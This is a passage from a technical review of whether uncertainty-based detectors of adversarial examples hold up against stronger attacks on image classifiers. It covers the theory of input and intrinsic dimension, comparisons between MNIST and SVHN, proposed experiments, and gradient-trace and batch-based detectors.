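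The theorem also fits poorly with the results on restricted attacks. According to Godfrey and colleagues, its analysis suggests that success under the maximum norm or straight-line distance should depend on the radius but not on how many dimensions the attacker controls. In their experiments, the number of dimensions had a large effect. They do not call this a contradiction, because the theorem gives limits and was not meant to predict exact success rates.

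If concentration applied to both datasets, we would expect faster failure on SVHN. The softmax network's clean error rates were 0.5% on MNIST and 4.8% on SVHN. If each dataset is treated as a unit sphere of its input dimension, the average distance to an error is at most about 0.092 on MNIST and 0.030 on SVHN. The SVHN distance is about a third of the MNIST distance, while the largest perturbation on SVHN was about two fifths as long as the largest on MNIST, so SVHN would be slightly easier to attack. But the calculation assumes an even spread, which real images lack, and part of the difference comes from the error rates rather than dimension.

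### Directions that training leaves unconstrained

The third argument makes the opposite assumption, that the data lie on a thin manifold, as in the off-manifold premise. If the photographs of the cup on a turntable had 784 pixels each, 782 directions would lead off their two-dimensional manifold. Ordinary training does little to control how the logits change along those directions.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) calls the number of off-manifold directions the codimension. A classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong just beside it. To withstand attacks of radius ε, it must be right throughout a tube of that radius around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the input, even if the manifold has only two.

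Their argument implies that the classifier will make errors, but not that it will be confident in them. It also depends on how the classifier extends its decisions away from the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point, which keeps the boundary roughly midway between well-sampled classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a classifier can be robust if the training points cover the manifold densely enough. The number of points required depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension, not the input dimension.

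#### A version that predicts confidence

A network can become confident off the manifold if it keeps unused weights. Imagine a linear model in which one input carries the label and 782 others are zero in every training image. Training never changes the weights on those 782 inputs, so they keep their random starting values. An attacker can make small changes to all 782 inputs, and the effects add up as in the first argument. Melamed and colleagues (2023) studied a similar effect in two-layer networks.

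Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this effect should fade if training continues to convergence, because the useful weights keep growing while the unused ones stay the same and eventually make almost no difference. Their own theory, which does not depend on starting values, assumes that the data form clusters and that each cluster has a small random offset in every input direction. The offset is the same for all images in a cluster, so it doesn't distinguish them from one another, but it helps the network recognise the cluster. The network learns to rely on the offset, and an attacker can then reverse it.

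For a two-layer ReLU network, Haldar and colleagues proved that an off-manifold attack exists whose largest change to any one input value is at most of the order of:

$$\frac{k\sqrt{\log g}}{g\,\tau}$$

Here k is the intrinsic dimension, g is the gap between the input dimension and k, and τ is the typical size of the offset. The expression leaves out a constant for the balance between classes. As g grows, the required change per value shrinks towards zero, even allowing for the smaller offsets that the theory assumes in larger spaces, while the straight-line length of the attack levels off. This is again because small changes add up. A length of 1 takes a change of 0.1 in each of 100 directions, but only 0.01 in each of 10,000.

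On the scale that Haldar and colleagues use in this theorem, the trained network's output is at least 1 in the correct direction for every training image, and the attack moves it to at least 1 in the wrong direction. The network is therefore at least as confident in its wrong prediction for the attacked input as in its correct prediction for the least certain training image. Further training multiplies all the outputs by a growing factor, so the network can become nearly certain of both predictions.

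However, the result covers only two-layer networks with two classes and cluster centres that are almost perpendicular to one another. It is also an upper limit with unknown constants, so we can't use it to calculate the radius at which an MNIST or SVHN detector should fail.

#### Does a higher intrinsic dimension help the attacker?

According to the formula, a higher intrinsic dimension makes an attack harder if the input dimension stays the same, because it raises k and reduces g, and both changes increase the limit on the required perturbation. This is the opposite of Kong and colleagues' explanation for SVHN. The theory can predict greater vulnerability on SVHN only because its images have more input values, and the smaller attack radius could outweigh that difference.

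For common image datasets, the gap between input dimension and intrinsic dimension is almost as large as the input dimension itself. Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of MNIST at 13 to 38 and that of CIFAR-10, whose images have the same number of values as SVHN's, at 9 to 32. The gaps are therefore about 750 to 770 for MNIST and 3,040 to 3,060 for CIFAR-10. Two of the three estimation methods gave CIFAR-10 a higher intrinsic dimension than MNIST, while the third gave it a lower one.

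#### Are the errors really off the manifold?

Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the data manifold, so off-manifold directions cannot account for every adversarial example. On-manifold and off-manifold examples may be two different problems. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, cite earlier work claiming that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary failures to generalise. A suitable network trained on enough data made no such errors on the concentric spheres, which fits that view.

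Results from adversarial training are harder to explain with the gap theory. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training should remove off-manifold attacks, because the perturbed training images extend in every input direction and so close the gap. But the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues still misclassified more than half of the images after 20 PGD steps. This may be because adversarial training covers small balls around individual training images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a realistic number of these balls can leave much of the tube around the manifold uncovered.

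## Do experiments support dimension as the cause?

Experiments support only part of the case for dimension. A 2026 study found that networks misclassify higher-resolution images after smaller changes per pixel, but it did not measure confidence or detection. SVHN probably has a higher intrinsic dimension than MNIST, as Kong and colleagues supposed, but the two datasets also differ in other ways that could make a detector fail sooner.

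### What else differs between MNIST and SVHN

The table lists the main differences in Kong and colleagues' experiment and the effect that each would probably have on SVHN detectors by itself.

| Difference | MNIST | SVHN | Likely effect on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack radius | 0.3 | 16/255 (0.063) | Later failure |
| Image content | White digits on black | Colour photographs | Earlier failure |
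| Clean accuracy of the softmax network | 99.5% | 95.2% | Earlier failure |
| Unfamiliar images rejected when that network accepts 95% of clean ones | 90.1% | 66.1% | Earlier failure |
| Training passes for most networks | 40 | 60 | Unclear |
| Limit on SDE-Net's noise during training | 20 | 5 | Unclear |

The smaller attack radius should have delayed failure on SVHN, because it limits how far PGD can push the margin past the decision boundary.

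Image content affects how much of the radius an attacker can use. Most pixels in a photograph can be made lighter or darker, but most MNIST pixels are pure black, and an attack that keeps pixels in the valid range cannot darken them. If following the gradient would mean darkening half of these black pixels, almost half of the image stays unchanged. In the linear example with equal weights, the MNIST attack could shift the margin 2.4 times as far as the SVHN attack without this restriction, but only about 1.2 times as far with it.

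Lower accuracy has a small direct effect on AUROC. Misclassified images make up 4.8% of the clean SVHN set, so even if all of them were more uncertain than every attacked image, AUROC would fall by at most 4.8 points. PGD starts on the wrong side of the boundary for these images, so it only makes the model more confident in its mistakes, which can lower AUROC by a similar amount. Together the two effects come to less than 10 points. Lower accuracy matters more as a sign that the margins on other images are small.

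Uncertainty on clean images can lower AUROC even if the attack has the same effect on both datasets. If every attacked image ends with an entropy of 0.3 nats, AUROC is 95% when 5% of clean images have higher entropy and 70% when 30% do. The rejection rates in the table suggest that clean SVHN images overlap more with unfamiliar images than clean MNIST images do. However, the MNIST test used SVHN photographs as the unfamiliar images and the SVHN test used CIFAR-10 images, so the rates are not directly comparable.

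SDE-Net had a lower calibration error on clean SVHN images than any of the six baselines, but it still quickly became overconfident under PGD. The deep ensemble was trained on the same images and did not decline rapidly. SVHN's dimension therefore cannot have caused the rapid failure alone, and the model must have contributed.

### Is SVHN's intrinsic dimension higher?

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. If data vary in d directions, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows roughly as r^d. Doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by about 4 in two dimensions and by about 1,000 in ten. Most neighbours of a point in a high-dimensional dataset are therefore at nearly the same distance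 from it.

The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) turns this into a number. If r_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate around that image is:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

With k = 3 and neighbours at distances of 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, the estimate is 6.1. If the distances are 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, it rises to 12.8. Pope and colleagues averaged the inverses of these local estimates over the images and inverted the result.

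| Neighbours used (k) | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| 20 | 13 | 19 | 26 |

SVHN's estimate is higher than MNIST's at every k, by 2 to 6 dimensions. Pope and colleagues also resized every dataset to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels and measured two classes at a time. Their lowest estimates were then 8.5 for SVHN and 7.5 for MNIST. The gap was small, but it suggests that SVHN's larger images don't fully explain its higher estimate.

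The absolute values are less certain than the order. A larger k reduces random error but increases the estimator's upward bias. The method also assumes that images are independent samples and that their density is constant within each neighbourhood, which nobody can confirm for photographs.

Pope and colleagues therefore tested the estimator on images with a known limit on their intrinsic dimension. They used BigGAN, a network that generates images from 128 input numbers, to make images of basenji dogs while varying only ten of those numbers. The estimates settled at around 10, though they were sensitive to k.

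Another method, TwoNN, uses only the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) ran both methods but used MLE by default because Pope and colleagues had found it more reliable for images. The paper also notes that neither method uses the labels. This is a limitation here because variation in lighting or background raises the estimate for SVHN even if it has nothing to do with which digit is shown.

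A gap of this size would have a small effect through concentration of measure. The distance to the nearest error shrinks only with the square root of the dimension, so going from MNIST's estimated dimension to SVHN's would bring errors 11% to 18% closer at the same error rate. The formula is only a rough guide in so few dimensions. The largest perturbation on SVHN was less than half as long as the largest on MNIST, which would more than cancel this effect.

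SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have the same input dimension, but Pope and colleagues estimated their intrinsic dimensions at 19, 23 and 26 respectively, using k = 20. For Hein and colleagues' networks trained on attacked noise images, the AUROCs under PGD at equal radii were 77.8% on SVHN, 26.7% on CIFAR-100 and 51.2% on CIFAR-10. The SVHN result fits the intrinsic-dimension explanation, but CIFAR-100 had a much lower AUROC than CIFAR-10 even though its estimated dimension is lower. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, which is another sign that other properties of a task can outweigh its dimension.

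#### An indirect route through accuracy

Intrinsic dimension may instead matter because it makes a task harder to learn. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free input numbers, and kept every picture at 32 by 32 pixels. The more free numbers they used, the more training pictures a ResNet-18 needed to reach the same test error.

They then kept 128 free numbers and varied the width of the images from 16 to 256 pixels, which made little or no difference to the number of images needed. If harder tasks leave clean images with smaller margins, a higher intrinsic dimension could weaken a detector without giving the attacker any geometric advantage. Low accuracy on SVHN would then be a step between dimension and the detector's failure rather than a separate cause.

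### The same images at different resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided many of the differences between MNIST and SVHN by shrinking the same photographs to several sizes. They used three tasks:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

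Each task used images 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide. For each task and width, the study trained four architectures under four conditions (no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising), making 192 networks in total.

The attack was a version of PGD that had no effective radius and stopped as soon as the label changed. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured distortion by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value. For each network, they reported the MSE at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of the images that the network originally classified correctly.

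The table gives the result for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The last two columns show the straight-line length of the perturbation, calculated by multiplying the MSE by the number of values in the image and taking the square root.

| Task | MSE at 64 pixels (millionths) | MSE at 400 pixels (millionths) | Length at 64 | Length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 43 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
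| Food-30 | 316 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

From the smallest images to the largest, which have 39 times as many values, the MSE required for an attack fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB, but the total length of the perturbation grew. In a linear model with a fixed margin and weight norm, the length would stay the same and the MSE would fall by a factor of 39. If the attacker had to enlarge the perturbation along with the image, the MSE would stay the same and the length would grow by a factor of about 6. The results lie between these two cases, so small changes do add up across more pixels, but less than the linear model predicts.

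The most robust network sometimes differed between the two sizes, but the trend also appears within single architectures. On Food-30, the required MSE fell by a factor of 8 for an undefended ResNet-50 and 28 for an undefended MobileNet. There were a few exceptions, such as the undefended MobileNet on ResynthDB, where the MSE was almost identical at 256 and 400 pixels.

One of the architectures helps to separate the attacker's advantage from changes in the network. It resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before passing it to CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, so the encoder's input size stays the same. The required MSE on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest pictures. This suggests that part of the effect comes from giving the attacker more pixels to control. The comparison is imperfect, because small pictures also contain less detail and the classifier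 on top of the encoder was trained separately at each size.

Accuracy cannot explain the trend, though it might explain the result on SVHN. Networks for the smaller images were typically less accurate, yet fooling them took larger distortions. However, the smallest images in the study had four times as many values as an SVHN photograph, so none of these tests covers the step from 784 values to 3,072.

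#### What the result implies for a detector

Like BIM-A, the attack left images near the decision boundary. The study shows that smaller changes per pixel are enough to reach that boundary at higher resolution. It did not record the model's confidence or any detection score, so it does not show that wrong predictions become more confident.

Under the linear model, if the attack continued, confidence would return to its original level at twice the distance to the boundary, or four times the MSE. For VegSeed at 400 pixels, that is an MSE of 173 millionths. At 64 pixels, an image at the 90% threshold would not yet have changed its label at that MSE. A detector tested at the same change per pixel could therefore be tested on confident errors at one resolution and unsuccessful attacks at the other. The published figures don't show whether real networks follow this pattern.

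Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also forced networks to choose a particular wrong class. On VegSeed, this took 3.8 times the MSE of an ordinary attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400 pixels, on average across target classes. This ratio also fell as the number of pixels increased on Food-30, but not on ResynthDB. Targeted attacks matter for ensembles because an attacker who wants low uncertainty must make the members agree on one wrong class. However, the researchers attacked networks one at a time, so their results do not show how easily several would agree.

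### Six uncertainty-aware models on two kinds of data

*Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry* (Penrod, Termotto and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing detectors. It compared MNIST with half moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. Half-moon points vary in both input dimensions, so they have no off-manifold directions, while MNIST digits have hundreds.

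The comparison covered Bayesian networks, deep ensembles, MC dropout and three methods that are new here:

- SWAG fits a bell curve to the weights that a network passes through late in training, and samples from it.
- DUQ measures the distance from an input to the centre of each class in the network's internal representation.
- SNGP limits how much the network can distort distances, so that its uncertainty rises further from the training data.

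Penrod and colleagues used an attack that doesn't use the target's gradients. They trained an ordinary network to imitate each target's predictions, ran PGD on that network and gave the resulting inputs to the target. The attack ran for 40 iterations on half moons and 50 on MNIST.

| Model | Accuracy under attack, half moons | Accuracy under attack, MNIST | Average perturbation length, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
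| Bayesian network | 39.9% | 90.2% | 2.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 39.6% | 85.9% | 10.9 |
| MC dropout | 36.9% | 90.4% | 3.3 |
| SWAG | 39.6% | 37.8% | 12.4 |
| DUQ | 30.6% | 43.5% | 8.7 |
| SNGP | 36.2% | 85.5% | 4.2 |

All six models did badly on half moons, and four of them did well on MNIST, which seems to be the opposite of what a dimension problem would produce. But the attacks on MNIST were far from equal, as the last column shows. Penrod and colleagues tuned each attack to fool the imitation network about equally often, and three of the four apparently robust models received much shorter perturbations than SWAG and DUQ. Only the deep ensemble kept high accuracy against a long perturbation. It is also unclear how the Bayesian network was trained on MNIST, because the description of its training matches variational inference, while the main text says that the study used HMC.

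The uncertainty results support the same conclusion as the accuracy results, but they come from tests on unfamiliar data, not attacks. On the half moons dataset, only DUQ and SNGP were clearly uncertain about distant clusters of points. After training on MNIST, all six models were more uncertain about Fashion-MNIST pictures than about digits.

To explain the difference, Penrod and colleagues built a third dataset whose points lie along a line in a two-dimensional space. The members of a deep ensemble separated the classes along the line, but their boundaries extended away from it at different angles. The models therefore disagreed off the line, and moving a point off it might cross one boundary without crossing the others. Changes along the line fooled all the models about equally.

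The off-manifold premise holds in this small example, which suggests that extra input dimensions can help a detector by giving models more room to disagree. But the changes in this test were random in size and direction along each axis, and a PGD attack would search for inputs on which the models agree on a wrong answer. Penrod and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can generally detect attacks on data like natural images. They report no detection scores for attacked images, and Feng and colleagues' 40-step PGD results on MNIST contradict this conclusion for most of the methods tested.

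### Failures that input dimension does not explain

High input dimension is not necessary for the failure. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, PGD almost completely reversed the detector's ranking for three of the four Dirichlet-based models on the Segment data, where each input has only 18 values.

Comparing Segment with MNIST at the same radius is unfair because the same straight-line distance allows a larger change per value when spread over Segment's 18 values than over MNIST's 784. Radii of 0.5 on Segment and 4.0 on MNIST allow more similar changes, averaging about 0.12 and 0.14 per value if both datasets use the same scale. All four models still had lower detection scores on Segment.

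Segment has only 2,310 examples, so its networks may not have learned well away from the training data. That explanation is less convincing for Sensorless Drive, which has 49 values per input and 58,509 examples. At a radius of 0.1, three of the four models had an AUC-PR below 50%, and the fourth scored 53.5%. The networks for both tabular datasets also had a different architecture from the MNIST networks, and their labels changed much more easily.

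Fashion-MNIST and MNIST have the same input dimension, 784 values per image. In Feng and colleagues' tests, HMC and both kinds of variational inference scored lower under PGD on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, even though the attack radius was a third as large. The difference must therefore come from the images or the trained networks.

These results are stronger evidence against input dimension as the cause than against intrinsic dimension. Images of clothing may vary in more independent ways than images of handwritten digits. Even Segment could have a higher intrinsic dimension than MNIST, since Segment's can be as high as 18 and Pope and colleagues' estimates for MNIST range from 7 to 13. A test of Kong and colleagues' explanation has to vary input dimension and intrinsic dimension separately.

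### An experiment that could separate the causes

Copying each MNIST pixel into a 2 by 2 block raises the input dimension without changing the information in the image or its intrinsic dimension. The enlarged images have 3,136 values, slightly more than an SVHN photograph. If a network averaged each block, it would behave exactly as before, and an attack with the same maximum change per pixel would have the same effect. If training instead keeps the weight norm fixed, the linear model predicts that the attack can shift the margin twice as far.

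In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by copying pixels, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive because the setting was so simple. They shrank detailed photographs, which is more realistic but also removes information. Using both methods would show whether the lost detail matters.

Researchers could raise only the intrinsic dimension by reusing Pope and colleagues' generated dog images, which are made from 16 to 128 free inputs at a fixed image size. The number of free inputs is only an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension, so researchers would also need to estimate the actual dimension from the images. For real photographs, Pope and colleagues suggest adding random noise in a chosen number of fixed directions. This guarantees a minimum intrinsic dimension, but training on noisy images may also change how a network responds to attacks.

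The networks need to be equally accurate across these datasets. Since a higher intrinsic dimension calls for more training images, researchers could add images until every network has the same clean error rate, then check that the clean margins also match. They should also repeat the test with the same number of training images for each dataset. If dimension harms the detector only when the number of images is equal, it does so by lowering accuracy.

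Each proposed cause then predicts a different pattern:

| Proposed cause | Copy pixels | Raise intrinsic dimension, with equal clean margins | Reduce clean margins on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | Earlier failure | No change | No change |
| Intrinsic dimension | No change | Earlier failure | No change |
| Small clean margins | No change | No change | Earlier failure |

Attack strength is harder to match, because matching the change per pixel and matching the straight-line length give different comparisons across dimensions. A better unit is r, the smallest radius that changes a given image's label. Researchers could run PGD at r, 2r and 3r, starting from the clean image and making every step the same fraction of the radius. The linear model predicts that detectors fail beyond 2r in any number of dimensions. If real detectors fail at the same multiple of r regardless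 of dimension, dimension matters only because it brings the boundary closer. If they fail at a smaller multiple in higher dimensions, dimension also makes the model gain confidence faster after the label changes.

The experiment would need to record the label, total and epistemic uncertainty, and AUROC at every iteration, with separate results for successful attacks. Existing studies have done parts of this. Pope and colleagues controlled both kinds of dimension but did not attack their networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did attack theirs, but stopped at the first error. Continuing those attacks to two or three times the distance to the boundary while recording confidence would show whether higher resolution leads to confident errors as well as making errors easier to cause.

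## Which detectors hold up as attacks grow stronger?

Nobody has yet shown that an uncertainty-based detector remains reliable against both long attacks and attackers who know how it works. The most promising alternatives measure something other than the model's confidence in one input. A 2022 detector that examines gradients detects PGD attacks better the longer they run, but misses short ones. Examining batches of images gives a 2026 detector excellent results, but only against five-step attacks.

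### Why did two detectors last longer than the rest?

In the 2020 experiment by Kong and colleagues, SDE-Net held up longest on MNIST as attacks grew stronger, and the deep ensemble held up longest on SVHN. The cause might be training on noisy images, disagreement between separately trained networks, or gradients too random for the attack to follow. Kong and colleagues did not test these explanations, but their other results help narrow them down.

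Training on noisy images is not enough by itself. The prior network and SDE-Net were both trained on noisy images, yet the prior network failed on MNIST and SDE-Net failed on SVHN. But the two models use these images differently, so the training might still help when combined with SDE-Net's internal noise.

The internal noise may also have weakened the attack, because a gradient from a single pass can have the wrong sign at many pixels. If the true gradient at a pixel is G and the random variation between passes has a standard deviation of s, an attacker who averages N passes gets the sign right with a probability of:

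$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{|G|\sqrt{N}}{s}\right)$$

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose G is a fifth of s. Steps with the wrong sign cancel steps with the right sign, so average progress is 2p − 1 times that of an attack that always gets the sign right.

| Passes averaged per step | Correct sign | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 16% |
| 10 | 74% | 47% |
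| 100 | 98% | 95% |

A pixel in the MNIST attack needs 39 steps in one direction to reach the edge of the allowed region. With one pass per step, 100 iterations would move it a net distance of only about 16 steps on average. SDE-Net's AUROC of more than 80% after 100 iterations might therefore have been measured against an attack that used less than half of its allowed radius.

MC dropout and the two Bayesian networks are also random, yet they fell below 70% on MNIST. SDE-Net's noise may have been stronger than theirs. Its training allowed four times as much noise on MNIST as on SVHN, where SDE-Net failed quickly. This difference fits the idea that random gradients protected SDE-Net on MNIST, but stronger noise also directly lowers the averaged confidence, which is how the detector is meant to work.

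Random gradients cannot explain the deep ensemble's result, because its five networks always give the same output for the same input. Disagreement between the networks is a more natural explanation, although an ensemble of the same size failed on MNIST. The attack may have been more limited on SVHN, where the largest perturbation was less than half as long as on MNIST, and fooling five networks in the same way probably takes a larger change than fooling one. If the attack followed the gradient of only one network, the result would be less impressive, since the other four would have had to make the same mistake by chance.

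To help separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the attack, averaging SDE-Net's predictions over 1, 10 and 100 passes before computing each gradient. If AUROC fell as the number of passes rose, random gradients had been protecting the detector. If AUROC stayed above 80%, the protection would come from the model itself, and researchers could then retrain SDE-Net without the noisy images while keeping its internal noise at the same level. For the deep ensemble, five passes give the exact gradient of the averaged prediction, so if it still detected the attack, the reason would be real disagreement among its members.

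The check requires 10,000 gradient computations per image because it makes 100 passes at each of 100 iterations. The ensemble needs five training runs and 2.9 million parameters, whereas SDE-Net has about 0.3 million because its layers share weights. At test time, however, the ensemble needs only five passes per image, compared with ten for SDE-Net and 50 each for MC dropout and the Bayesian networks.

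### A detector that gains from more iterations

Zhou and Patel's 2022 method detects the unusually linear response that a long PGD attack produces. It attacks each input image with six small BIM steps. The true label is unknown, so these steps raise the loss on the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. For an image that has already been attacked, that is often the true class, because PGD has pushed its probability so low.

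The detector computes the gradient of each logit at the starting image and after every step, which gives seven gradients per class. It then compares them in pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \cos\left(\nabla f_n(x + \delta_i),\ \nabla f_n(x + \delta_j)\right)$$

Here f_n is the logit of class n, and δ_i is the change after i steps. The cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a linear network every cosine would be 1. The gradients are more closely aligned from the start if the image has already been attacked, while on a clean image they line up only as the detector's own attack proceeds.

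The detector takes the class with the most consistent gradients, summarises its cosines in two numbers and passes them to a simple classifier. Zhou and Patel trained that classifier on only 50 clean images and their attacked copies. The table shows how it performed on CIFAR-10, at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, against BIM attacks of different lengths with a radius of 16/255.

| Attack steps | Attacked images detected | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
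|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 22.4% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| 25 | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 79.2% | 0.0% |

Detection improves with each increase in the number of attack steps, whereas the confidence-based detectors in Kong and colleagues' experiment got worse. But an attacker gains almost nothing by going beyond five steps, which already fool the classifier on more than 96% of images. The detector catches only 7.1% of five-step attacks. Shorter attacks also tend to make smaller perturbations, so the table may reflect the effects of both step count and perturbation size.

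A confidence threshold might catch the short attacks that this detector misses, but attacks of intermediate length could evade both. At eight steps, the classifier's accuracy was already below 1% and the trace detector caught fewer than a quarter of the attacks. Zhou and Patel do not report the model's confidence on these images, so it is unclear how many would also pass a confidence test.

The perturbation radius matters as much as the number of attack steps. Against 100-step BIM on CIFAR-10, the detector caught no attacks at a radius of 4/255, even though they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6.4%. It caught 32.3% of attacks at 8/255. It worked best on a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet, catching 77.3% at 8/255 and 97.9% at 16/255.

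Changing the kind of attack defeats the detector more easily. When the detector wasn't given the radius, it flagged 30.9% of ordinary BIM attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 3.4% of FGSM attacks and 1.2% of C&W attacks, compared with 1.5% of clean images. It flagged only 2.1% of BIM attacks that used a different loss function, although these were also iterative and just as damaging to the labels. The detector recognises the continuation of an attack much like its own, and an attack with a different loss moves the image in a different direction.

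Zhou and Patel also tried two attacks that had broken similar detectors. The first imitated the logits of a clean image from another class. At a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it lowered detection from 79.2% to 48.0%, but left 38% of the images correctly classified. The second moved each image back towards the decision boundary and lowered detection only to 74.4%.

They did not run an attack that directly suppresses the trace, which they consider too computationally demanding. It requires second derivatives of the logits, and a full table of those for one ImageNet image takes 84.4 GiB of memory. But the attacker does not need the full table, because standard software can compute its product with a vector without storing it, so memory is a weaker barrier than it seems.

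The trace sometimes reveals the original label as well. On the Swin Transformer, BIM at 16/255 reduced accuracy to zero, and replacing each flagged prediction with the least likely class restored it to 97.9%. On a ResNet-152, the same correction restored only 0.4%. The detector is also slow. ImageNet's 1,000 classes require 1,000 backward passes at each of the seven points, so Zhou and Patel could test only 512 ImageNet pictures. The detector does not combine well with adversarial training, because that training makes a network respond almost linearly to clean images too.

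Hidden layers can also provide evidence that does not depend on confidence. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) run an image through a Bayesian network several times, collect the values in selected hidden layers, and measure how far their distribution is from the one that training images of the predicted class produce. An attacked image that the network labels "automobile" with great confidence may still have hidden values unlike those for images of real automobiles.

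Li and colleagues prove, under a linear approximation, that random weights never reduce the distance between clean and attacked outputs. But random weights may also increase the distances among clean images, so detection may not improve. The useful layers also depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD changed the deeper layers most and C&W the earlier ones. Li and colleagues choose layers by testing which best separate known attacks from clean images, so the choice may not suit a new attack.

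### Flagging inputs that are too certain

If PGD often makes attacked images less uncertain than clean ones, a detector could use a two-sided test, which accepts only inputs whose uncertainty scores fall between a lower and an upper threshold.

The two-class example with five images shows the benefit of this. Clean margins ran from −6 to −2, and each attack step raised them by 1. Suppose both kinds of detector accept every clean image. The one-sided detector rejects any image more uncertain than all the clean ones, and the two-sided detector also rejects any image more certain than all the clean ones.

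| Step | Misclassified | Flagged, one-sided | Flagged, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 8 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The second threshold catches attacks that run too long, but at step 8 the attacked margins mirror the clean ones and neither detector flags anything. An attacker who knows about the test can stop there. The timing doesn't have to be exact, since for the image that starts at −4, stopping anywhere from step 6 to step 10 gives a wrong label with an ordinary level of uncertainty.

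More elaborate uncertainty scores have the same weakness. Malinin and Gales's attack tries to make the model output the original Dirichlet parameters with those of two classes swapped. If the output matches this target exactly, every uncertainty score stays the same, so a two-sided test on any of those scores could not detect the attack.

The second threshold has drawbacks even when the attacker knows nothing about it. If the system may reject 5% of clean images and splits that allowance equally between the two ends, it must raise the upper threshold and accept some uncertain inputs it would otherwise have rejected. The lower threshold rejects the clean images that are easiest for the model to classify. Softmax probabilities may also be too coarse for setting this threshold because the confidence on many clean images can round to exactly 1, a problem that logits avoid.

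### Attacks that leave the labels alone

An attacker can also defeat a detector without causing new errors. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack designed to make a network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong, while keeping each predicted label the same. The attack left accuracy unchanged but made the networks more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones.

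Suppose a classifier gets 75 of 100 images right and the system withholds the 25 least confident answers. If the errors all have the lowest confidence, the system withholds every error and the remaining answers are all correct. If the ranking is completely reversed, the system withholds 25 correct answers, and only 50 of the remaining 75 are right (67%). The classifier's overall accuracy is 75% in both cases, so monitoring it would not reveal the change.

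Galil and El-Yaniv's attack worked on ImageNet classifiers that used softmax confidence, MC dropout or deep ensembles, and very small perturbations caused serious damage. The deep ensemble declined more slowly on SVHN under a label attack, but that doesn't show that it would resist an attack on the uncertainty itself.

### Testing a batch instead of one input

An attacker can fairly easily match the uncertainty of one clean image, but matching the distribution of a whole set of clean images is harder. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones and decides whether the two come from the same distribution.

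Scoring images in batches helps partly because averaging reduces random variation. If an attack shifts the score by half a standard deviation, a detector that falsely flags 5% of clean inputs would catch 13% of attacked images when scoring them one at a time. Averaging the score over a batch of 10 attacked images would raise the detection rate to 47%, and a batch of 50 would raise it to 97%.

A batch also has properties that a single input lacks. If ten images all have a margin of exactly 4, each is ordinary, but the lack of variation is suspicious. USAD's first statistic, the variance discrepancy, measures variation of this kind in the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. With a similarity score ℓ that is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 for very different ones, the spread of a batch Z and the resulting statistic are:

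$$V(Z) = 1 - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\ \ell\left(f(z_i), f(z_j)\right), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = \left(V(X) - V(Y)\right)^2$$

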